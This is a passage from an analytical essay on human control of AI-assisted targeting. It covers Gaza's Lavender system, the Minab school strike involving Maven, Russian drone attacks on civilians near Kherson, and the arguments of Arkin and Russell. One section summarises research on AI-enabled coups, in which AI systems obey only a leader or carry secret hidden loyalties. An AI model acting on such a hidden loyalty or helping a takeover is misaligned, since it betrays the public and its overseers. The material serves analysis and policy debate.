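At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One officer working eight-hour days would finish in 26 days. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre early in the war, which allows a rough comparison with slower checks:

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Work for each of 300 people |
|---|---|---|
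| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours, or 77 eight-hour days |

The table gives an idea of how much time the short check saved, but its figures are not records of actual work. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, the IDF denies that a kill list of 37,000 people existed, and the 300 soldiers had other targets to vet. Spending five hours on every name would have taken the whole centre about eleven weeks. One intelligence officer defended the shortcut, saying that an army at war has no time to build a case against each junior militant.

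A man asleep at home is seldom as urgent a threat as the missiles that the Patriot crews thought they saw. One of Abraham's sources described a case in which the army located a target at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had moved by then, and two other families were inside. Those seven hours were long enough for even the slowest check in the table.

A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked, or about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. The figure of 3,700 is much less certain than it looks:

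- The army's own staff judged the sample, and no outsider has audited their work. They tested for links to Hamas, which a man might have without being a fighter.
- A sample of 300, for instance, would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
- The error rate depends on the threshold. Suppose that 27,000 people have high scores and a tenth of them are wrongly marked, and that a lower threshold adds 10,000 more, of whom four in ten are wrongly marked. The list then contains 6,700 errors, or 18 per cent.

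None of this shows how many people died because of Lavender. Aircraft did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and some targets were away from home while other people were in the house. According to the last part of the investigation published by +972 Magazine, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets to save time, so it often did not know whether the target had died or who else had. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks but does not separate fighters from civilians.

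### Errors of the software and choices made by people

Most of the danger to civilians would have remained even with better software. One officer gave the example of a house containing a Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose aircraft bomb 100 houses like this, Lavender has correctly identified the militant in 90 of them, and everyone inside dies. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. In the ten houses where the software marked the wrong man, 110 civilians die, including the ten men themselves. The other 900 die in strikes that hit the intended target. In this invented case, perfect software would have prevented 11 per cent of the civilian deaths.

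People decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Kingsley reports, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In previous wars with Hamas, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. Abraham's sources put the new limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20, and B. said it fell to five after a week, then rose again. A second order capped the total at 500 endangered civilians a day, but the leadership removed that cap two days later. A senior officer told the Times that Israel's leaders believed they faced an existential threat. The army says it obeys the law and that Hamas places its fighters among civilians.

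The army's two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, show the effect the change of rules could have. In 2014 the army telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a family home he was visiting, without warning, and killed him and 20 of his relatives, including a two-month-old boy. The army had identified him correctly, and it did not give blanket approval to Lavender's lists until well after the strike.

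Software affected the scale of the bombing. The air force used up much of its vetted target list within days, and two people told the Post that the Gospel let the campaign continue without a pause. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The officer who approves one file sees one suspected militant and one estimate of civilian harm, and cannot judge from these whether the campaign as a whole is excessive.

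The estimate of civilian harm could also be wrong. Officers often took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the area's residents who seemed to have left, based on phone signals. If half seemed to have left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. But displaced families crowded together, and phones went dead in power cuts. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. People kept using an estimate they had reason to distrust, so the software's error is hard to separate from the human choice.

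### Whether approval amounted to control

The case for calling this human control is stronger when it includes the decisions people made before the 20-second check. They chose the training data, tested a sample, set the threshold and decided how much civilian harm to accept. Factories also control quality by testing samples, and an army may sensibly spend its analysts' time on the most important targets. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

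A sample can show how often a method fails, but it cannot identify the particular man who was marked because he had borrowed a phone. Individual approval was supposed to do that. The officer with 20 seconds to decide could stop the strike but, if the reports are right, had no information that would give him a reason to. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracking failed, because the man's civilian status could not change the outcome. The officer's role was very close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

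Requiring more approvals would not necessarily have helped, because reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. One former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew the difference. A commander who reads "confirmed militant" without learning that someone confirmed it only by hearing a male voice is relying on the first check rather than making a second one. American commanders faced similar questions over the Maven system in the Iran war, and experiments have tested how readily people defer to advice from machines.

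The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. But it sets no permitted error rate, so the army could argue that 90 per cent accuracy was good enough. It would have more trouble defending a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior militant, because its own rules require a separate judgment for each strike. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Because the system is still secret, such a conclusion has to rest heavily on the disputed testimony.

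The army's records might show how carefully reviewers checked the names on Lavender's list. If a tenth of the names were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected at least that many. A rejection rate near zero would mean they were approving whatever Lavender marked.

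## The strike on the Minab school in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was on American planners' list of military targets, which had gone through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by Palantir. Maven proposed targets and people decided which to attack, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon.

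### From naval base to school

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, so the building's military listing had once been correct. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, took down watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

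Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about what the United States knew of these changes. The Los Angeles Times published their account, the fullest so far, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Commercial satellite images suggest that the dividing walls and new entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly.

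By 2019 an American intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. NDTV's *US Strike On Iran School That Killed 150 May Be 'War Crime'* adds that the analyst had identified the former military site as a working elementary school. In February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied Central Command (Centcom) with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. The US government could therefore have learned that the building was a school from its own records, without better satellites or software.

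### A thousand targets in a day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the target list at Centcom, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

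Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture that staff use to plan and coordinate operations. Its AI tools included Anthropic's language model, Claude, though Claude's role in this strike, if any, is not public. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including judging how well each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

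People still had to approve the result. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all handle a target. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times on the preliminary inquiry, reports that Centcom officers used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this.

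The Pentagon's civilian-protection specialists never reviewed the site. Their review was never mandatory, but it had become routine. Their job includes mapping the civilians around a target, judging whether any are likely to be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Officials blamed the lack of a review on the cuts and on a decision to leave the specialists out of planning.

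The final command was the order to launch. A Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen and does not evaluate what is there. Crews can redirect newer versions in flight, but they need a reason to do so.

### The missiles and the dead

The missiles hit on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were present, according to Just Security. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the UN investigators' account, in which children moved upstairs after a missile hit the lower floor, and the next missile hit that upper floor.

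Sources disagree on how many missiles hit the school. Bloomberg reports two, which hit the building and its grounds, and the UN investigators also found that the school was hit twice. Just Security reports three, and Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports at least three. An Associated Press investigation, cited in DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, established only that at least one American missile hit the school. Some of the disagreement may be about the boundary between the school and the base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures in the adjacent compound, and the UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the two sites.

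The death tolls differ as well:

| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, in March | at least 175 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 123 |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | more than 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | more than 150 | about 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The prosecutor's figure of 156 dead is the most useful because it comes with a breakdown, which includes 73 boys and 47 girls who were pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Many early reports wrongly called this a girls' school. The UN mission's total for Minab and a second strike that day was 178, which also leaves 156 for Minab after subtracting the 22 people killed in the second strike. Iranian media still use 168, and there has been no final count.

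Nobody outside the US military knows whether anyone reconsidered the target between missile strikes. If crews had programmed all the missiles in advance, the principal's phone calls could not have made a difference.

### What investigators found, and what the Pentagon has kept back

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, which is not known to have any Tomahawks. By early March a preliminary review had found American forces likely responsible, and the Pentagon opened what Lawfare describes as an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, a fact-finding inquiry directed by a commander. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Trump said in June that "mistakes are made",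 and in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the school building was the "intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It found no evidence of military use, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's finding that the failure to update the targeting databases and verify the building was "beyond mere negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

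That last step is open to challenge. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, argued that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error caused by an outdated database falls well short of that standard. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted less, holding that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include doing so recklessly. But even recklessness requires awareness of the risk. The US government did not reply to the mission's request for information, so the mission presumably had to infer what American officers knew from what they could easily have found out. There is much less disagreement about the duty to verify, and Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also describes an apparent failure to check the target.

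White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the UN Human Rights Council, which created the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The White House did not address the substance of the findings. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report while its own investigation continued.

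That investigation had been nearly complete for several months by September, according to the officials involved. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the results until after the elections at the earliest. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon appears not to have published the report. A House bill would give the Armed Services Committee the final version within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished. Iran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of Iranian reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

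The public therefore knows about Maven's role mostly from unnamed officials. They had direct knowledge of the inquiry but may have had reasons to share the blame with a contractor or political superiors.

### The case for "human error, not AI"

Officials said early on that an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and a good deal of evidence supports them. The listing became wrong years before Maven became central to American targeting. People failed to update it and left the analyst's note where planners would not see it. Officers then turned the listing into coordinates without comparing it with a recent picture. Nothing made public shows that Maven misread an image or invented a target. The case differs in this respect from Lavender, whose scores were themselves guesses about who was a militant.

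Armed forces also make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

Palantir used the same reasoning in its reply. A spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven.

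Human error fits the known facts about Minab better than the other possible causes of harm. The planners apparently meant to attack a naval base, and they failed to check that the building was still part of one. The UN mission's finding of recklessness would make that failure much more serious, but it does not mean that anyone intended to kill schoolchildren.

### How software, speed and staffing shaped the error

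The "not AI" half of the verdict is weaker, because people are less likely to check something they think has already been checked. If an officer believes that Maven flags stale records, an unflagged record looks current, but the missing flag is no evidence of that if the software never checks for stale records. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification into the strike plan, giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

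Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. A contract can make the government responsible for checking the data while the people using the software assume that it does the checking, with the result that nobody checks. The people familiar with the contracts said it was not uncommon for users to understand such tools differently from the contractual terms. The officers who relied on Maven in this way lacked one part of meaningful human control, an understanding of what kinds of mistake the system would let through.

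Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible in February. The change doesn't prove that the earlier design was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs.

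Speed made the missing check more dangerous. To use invented figures, suppose that one listing in 200 is out of date and that an imagery specialist needs 15 minutes to compare a listing with a recent satellite picture. A list of 20 targets will probably contain no outdated listings, but a list of 1,000 will contain about five. Checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 people. Even if each check took several times longer, the work would cost little compared with the air campaign. Because buildings do not move, specialists could have done it weeks earlier. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, the planners did not think a missile was coming at them, and the United States chose the day and pace of the attack.

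The number of people who review a target is a poor guide to how well they have checked it. Suppose four reviewers each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing that a listing is out of date. If each examines the site independently, the chance that all four miss the problem is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1 per cent. If only the first examines the site and the others rely on that reviewer's conclusion, the chance stays at about 30 per cent. The process that approved the school as a target seems to have been closer to the second arrangement, or worse. Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the old classification would not have discovered the error.

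Civilian-protection specialists might have broken this dependence, because they start by asking who lives, works or studies in a place. The officials did not say that a review by these specialists would have saved the school, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts. But the staffing cuts made a full review very difficult. At the same assumed 15 minutes per target, Centcom's former team of ten could have reviewed 1,000 sites in about three working days, while the one remaining person would have needed more than six weeks.

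Of these causes, the outdated listing is the best supported, and connecting the two intelligence systems would probably have prevented the strike with or without Maven. The pace and the staffing cuts removed chances to catch the error. Maven's contribution is harder to measure because it depends on what particular officers believed about the software and whether they would have checked the site without it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, the Pentagon has interviewed service members involved in the strike, so its unpublished report may show how much Maven contributed.

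### Who takes the blame

Investigators who settle on human error too quickly can turn the operator of an automated system into what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car built to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

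One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light in the control room went out when the controls signaled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators did make mistakes, but the designers had given them a light that showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. An officer who takes the lack of a warning in Maven as a sign that the intelligence is current would make a similar mistake.

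Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the officer who entered the coordinates for the Minab strike. That officer worked from another agency's listing, at a pace set by political leaders, and without specialists whom the defense secretary had removed. But the comparison is imperfect, because Elish was most concerned with operators who have limited control over a machine, and Centcom's staff could have looked up a recent satellite image at any point in the planning.

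The opposite danger is that "the system failed" becomes a way of blaming nobody. Officials attributed the strike to a cascade of preventable failures, and most of these were decisions somebody made. Someone demanded an assault on that scale, someone cut the civilian-protection teams, and someone left the analyst's notes disconnected from the targeting database. These people were further from the launch than the officer with the coordinates, but several had more power to prevent the strike.

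According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic than a war crimes prosecution, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. They would have to show only that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it. The charge applies only to uniformed service members, so an officer who failed to update the school's record could face a court martial, but Hegseth and Palantir's civilian engineers could not.

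## Deliberate drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Russian drone pilots stationed across the river from Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, could see on live video that the people below were civilians, and attacked them anyway. By contrast, the officers who put the Minab school on a target list apparently mistook it for part of a naval base. The Kherson attacks were a clear case of misuse, and UN investigators have concluded that they were murder.

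### What the UN investigators found

Ukraine retook Kherson in November 2022, and Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro, which has been the front line there since. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine consists of three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Its paper *They are hunting us* (2025) dates the start of systematic drone attacks on civilians to July 2024 and documents them in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river bank. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

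The pilots mostly flew commercial quadcopters adapted to drop explosives. The drone's camera showed them the target in real time, usually in daylight. They followed people who were cycling, walking a dog or waiting for a bus. In January 2025 a 33-year-old man hid under a tree, and the pilot held the drone above him. He jumped aside just before the explosive fell, and it injured his leg in five places. When attacking cars, some pilots waited until the passengers opened the doors, which probably made the blast deadlier. Pilots also hit ambulances, which have special protection under the law of war.

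The investigators interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos of attacks, matching 124 of them to exact locations. Telegram channels linked to the Russian drone units had published this footage. One channel with more than 50,000 followers posted almost every day, often warning that any vehicle in the "red zone" was a legitimate target. The investigators found no soldiers or military equipment nearby in the incidents they investigated.

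Hundreds of videos of drone attacks on civilians appeared over many months, and the investigators knew of no attempt by the Russian authorities to stop the attacks or the posts, which makes it hard to blame a few rogue pilots. The footage cannot show what share of the units' flights targeted civilians, because the units choose which videos to publish. Both armies also use the same kinds of drone against each other's troops.

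In October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of river in three provinces, where local authorities had counted over 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Pilots also burned houses. One drone would break a hole in the roof, a second would drop an explosive through it, and others would hover nearby to keep people from putting out the fire. The pilots' units all belonged to the "Dnepr" Group of Forces. In July 2025 its commander, Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for coordinating the group's drones and tracking their use. If the system works as he described, his headquarters could find out what the pilots were doing.

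The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians and the crime against humanity of murder, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians in line with the policy of a state or organisation. In May 2025 it thought that the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer, because they had driven thousands of people from their homes, and by October it had concluded that they did. The Commission is not a court and cannot convict anyone. Human Rights Watch (2025) investigated separately and was a little more cautious, writing that the attackers appeared to be acting "deliberately or recklessly".

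The attacks have continued. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, more than UN monitors had recorded in any earlier month. That total covers all of Ukraine and does not show how many of the attacks were deliberate. UA.News' *In Komyshany, in the Kherson region, a Russian drone killed a local* (2026) describes the death of a 59-year-old man on 26 November.

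Russia denies all of this in general terms. Evstigneeva told the UN General Assembly in February 2026 that Russia "does not carry out deliberate strikes on civilians" and that Ukrainian troops systematically do (*Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva*). She did not mention Kherson or address the videos. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) report in *The number of civilian casualties from long-range Russian attacks has increased* that Russia does not recognise the Commission and has ignored 41 of its appeals since 2022.

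The accusation against Ukraine remains unresolved because the Commission could not enter Russian-held territory, and the former residents it interviewed had not witnessed drone attacks on civilians there. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* cites UN monitors who attributed 89 per cent of civilian casualties from short-range drones to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory. The other 11 per cent probably includes civilians killed and injured by drones in Russian-held territory.

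### Full control, used against civilians

The Kherson pilots do better on most of the five questions about human control than the Patriot crews or the officers who approved names from Lavender. They could see who the target was, they understood their simple weapon, and they could break off the attack at any point before releasing the explosive. The "red zone" was also a kind of limit on the area. The only question without a good answer yet is who is accountable for the result.

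The pilots' control over the drones made the attacks deadlier, because they could wait for a car door to open before striking, which is impossible with a mine or an artillery shell. The attacks were already illegal. Requiring a person to approve each one would have protected nobody, because a person did approve each one. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would not apply either, because the pilots chose the victims.

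Autonomy could still make such a campaign worse. People in Kherson protect themselves with jammers and with nets hung over roads. ABC News' *The basement saved me* (2026) reports that Russian pilots increasingly avoid jamming by controlling their drones through fibre-optic cables. A drone that found its own victims would not need a radio link or a cable.

Software for autonomous attacks on civilians could be crude. The main technical obstacle to using autonomous weapons lawfully is that it is very difficult for a drone to tell a soldier from a farmer, which hardly matters to someone who wants to attack civilians. In December 2024 a Russian channel posted a video of an attack on three civilians repairing a roof, with a caption promising to destroy "everything that moves". Software that detects movement is much simpler than software that identifies soldiers.

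Investigators would also have less evidence. In Kherson they could infer the pilots' intent from video of what the pilots saw. After the petrol station deaths in Zaporizhzhia, specialists had to rely on wreckage.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear or hatred

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that autonomous weapons could make war crimes rarer. His book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) grew out of research for the US Army. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully because they are frightened or exhausted, or want revenge for a dead friend. A robot feels no anger, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime.

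Arkin cited a 2006 survey in which US Army medical staff questioned soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by unnecessarily hitting them or damaging their property. Those who reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. This is decent evidence that emotion contributes to abuse, although hitting a civilian is far less serious than a massacre.

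Arkin's proposed design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each shot before the robot can fire. It allows a shot only if the robot's orders require it and no stored rule forbids it. It then searches for the weapon and aim that would harm the fewest civilians, and blocks the shot if the expected harm is still too great. Arkin did not claim that anyone could build a reliable version yet. He wanted robots to be used alongside soldiers for narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and only once they followed the law better than people do.

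The governor depends on what the robot perceives. If the robot misidentifies a farmer as a soldier, every later check will start from that mistake. The bigger problem is that even a robot with perfect perception would follow someone's orders. The Commission found a policy behind the Kherson attacks, with units, supplies and commanders assigned to it. That policy would remain even if the pilots felt no hatred, and an obedient machine would carry it out without hesitation. Human Rights Watch similarly warned in *Losing Humanity* that such robots would suit dictators whose own troops might refuse to fire on the population.

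Soldiers sometimes refuse to kill civilians, and a few try to stop others from doing it. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and advancing US troops, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the villagers. But refusal is rare. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, Poland. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Russia has found enough pilots willing to attack civilians around Kherson for more than two years.

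Arkin can reply that a governor would refuse unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do. That may be true in an army that wants such orders refused, but the army also writes the governor's rules and can remove them. Arkin's robots might reduce the crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes, but not those that commanders order.

### Russell's case about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more worried about how many weapons one person could launch. He helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film shown at the UN talks in Geneva in 2017, in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to kill politicians and students. An attacker whose weapons each need a person to guide them can use only as many at once as he has people, but one person can launch as many unsupervised weapons as he can buy. Russell concludes that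 small, cheap autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They could also be more selective than a nuclear bomb, killing people of a certain age, sex or ethnic group without destroying the city.

Suppose an attacker wants to carry out 1,000 drone attacks, each with a 20-minute flight. If he spreads them over an hour, he needs roughly as many people as the attacks take in total hours of human work. If all the drones must strike within the same minute, each pilot can fly only one.

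| What a person does for each attack | People needed over an hour | People needed for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the drone for all 20 minutes | 334 | 1,000 |
| Flies it until software takes over for the last 36 seconds | 324 | 1,000 |
| Spends 20 seconds approving a target that software has found | 6 | 334 |
| Nothing, after one person launches the whole group | 1 | 1 |

These attacks are invented, and the table leaves out the people who charge, arm and carry the drones. At ten minutes per drone, that work would take about 167 hours. A few people could do it over several weeks without knowing the target.

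Terminal guidance barely changes the number of people needed. When the attacks are spread over an hour, most of the reduction comes from software that flies the drone and finds the target, even if a person still approves each attack. Russell's worry therefore also applies to some weapons with a human in the loop. Requiring approval limits the scale much more when the attacks have to be sudden, because the 334 accomplices needed are hard to recruit and keep quiet.

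Fewer people also means fewer chances for someone to refuse. At Józefów, about 2.4 per cent of the men stepped aside immediately. If each participant independently had that chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be more than 99.9 per cent among 334 people, 14 per cent among six, and 2.4 per cent with one. People influence one another, so these figures are only a guide. One refusal might not stop an attack, and a dozen did not stop the shootings at Józefów. But a person who refuses could give a warning or become a witness.

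Nobody is publicly known to have carried out an attack like the one in the film. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the 117 drones in the Spiderweb operation had 117 operators. Chinese companies have flown displays of more than 10,000 drones from a single computer, but those drones followed planned paths and did not look for targets.

Paul Scharre objected to the film in 2017, arguing that nets, jammers and other defences would blunt such an attack. Evidence from Kherson partly supports him, since drone attacks there far outnumbered casualties. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine quotes the provincial governor, who counted about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days in the summer of 2024, with seven people killed and 112 injured. At that rate, roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks, 1,000 attacks would kill or injure about 36 people. However, some of the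 3,300 were probably aimed at buildings or equipment, and a surprise attack on an unprotected crowd would be far deadlier.

The governor's count, which works out at 110 attacks a day, also suggests that a terror campaign does not need autonomy. Even if each attack took a pilot an hour, 14 pilots working eight-hour shifts could have flown them all. Russell's argument is strongest for a sudden massacre, but emptying a city slowly takes far fewer people than one might infer from it.

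### Armed groups and coups

Armed groups already attack people with piloted drones. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels have used similar drones against rivals and villages. No such group is publicly confirmed to have killed someone with a drone that selected its own target, but this could plausibly happen in the future. The hardware is cheap, and a group that does not care whom it kills in a crowd can accept errors that a law-abiding army could not.

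Leaders could also use obedient machines to seize power in their own countries. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, which gives soldiers and officials a chance to stop them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders later testified that they did not carry out orders to drag legislators out, and parliament voted against the decree within hours. Robots that obeyed the president might have removed the legislators.

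Davidson and his co-authors think a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outside experts test the systems for hidden loyalties, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers.

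No such coup has happened. It would probably require machines that can hold buildings and arrest people, which attack drones cannot do. The recommendation that AI systems refuse to help has the same weakness as Arkin's governor, because a leader who controls the software could remove the refusal. Having several suppliers and outside testers would at least make it harder to remove it secretly.

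## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

People who mean to obey the law can still attack the wrong target if they are given bad advice. In Gaza and at Minab, software helped produce the target lists that people approved, but the public evidence cannot show what the same people would have decided without the software. Experiments are better suited to that question because researchers can give people the same task with good advice, bad advice or none.

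Researchers look for automation bias and for the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that following it would bring better results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were less willing to rely on a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human.

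### Counting both mistakes

Suppose that software labels vehicles as military or civilian and is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and that a human reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the software mislabels 100 and the reviewer corrects 20 of them, leaving 80 wrong decisions, or 8 per cent. If she also overrules 5 per cent of the 900 correct labels, she adds 45 mistakes, and the error rate rises to 12.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the software alone.

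The general rule for a yes-or-no decision is:

share of wrong decisions = (error rate × share of wrong advice accepted) + ((1 − error rate) × share of correct advice overruled)

| Reviewer (software wrong in 10% of cases) | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice overruled | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Defers, never overrules correct advice | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Defers, sometimes overrules correct advice | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
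| Checks well | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Distrusts the software | 10% | 20% | 19% |

The reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the software's wrong labels makes fewer errors than the software alone only if she overrules fewer than about one in 45 of its correct labels.

The total counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a "military" label spares an enemy truck, while one who wrongly overrules a "civilian" label may kill a family. Distrust therefore protects civilians when the software recommends an attack and endangers them when it recommends holding off.

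### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

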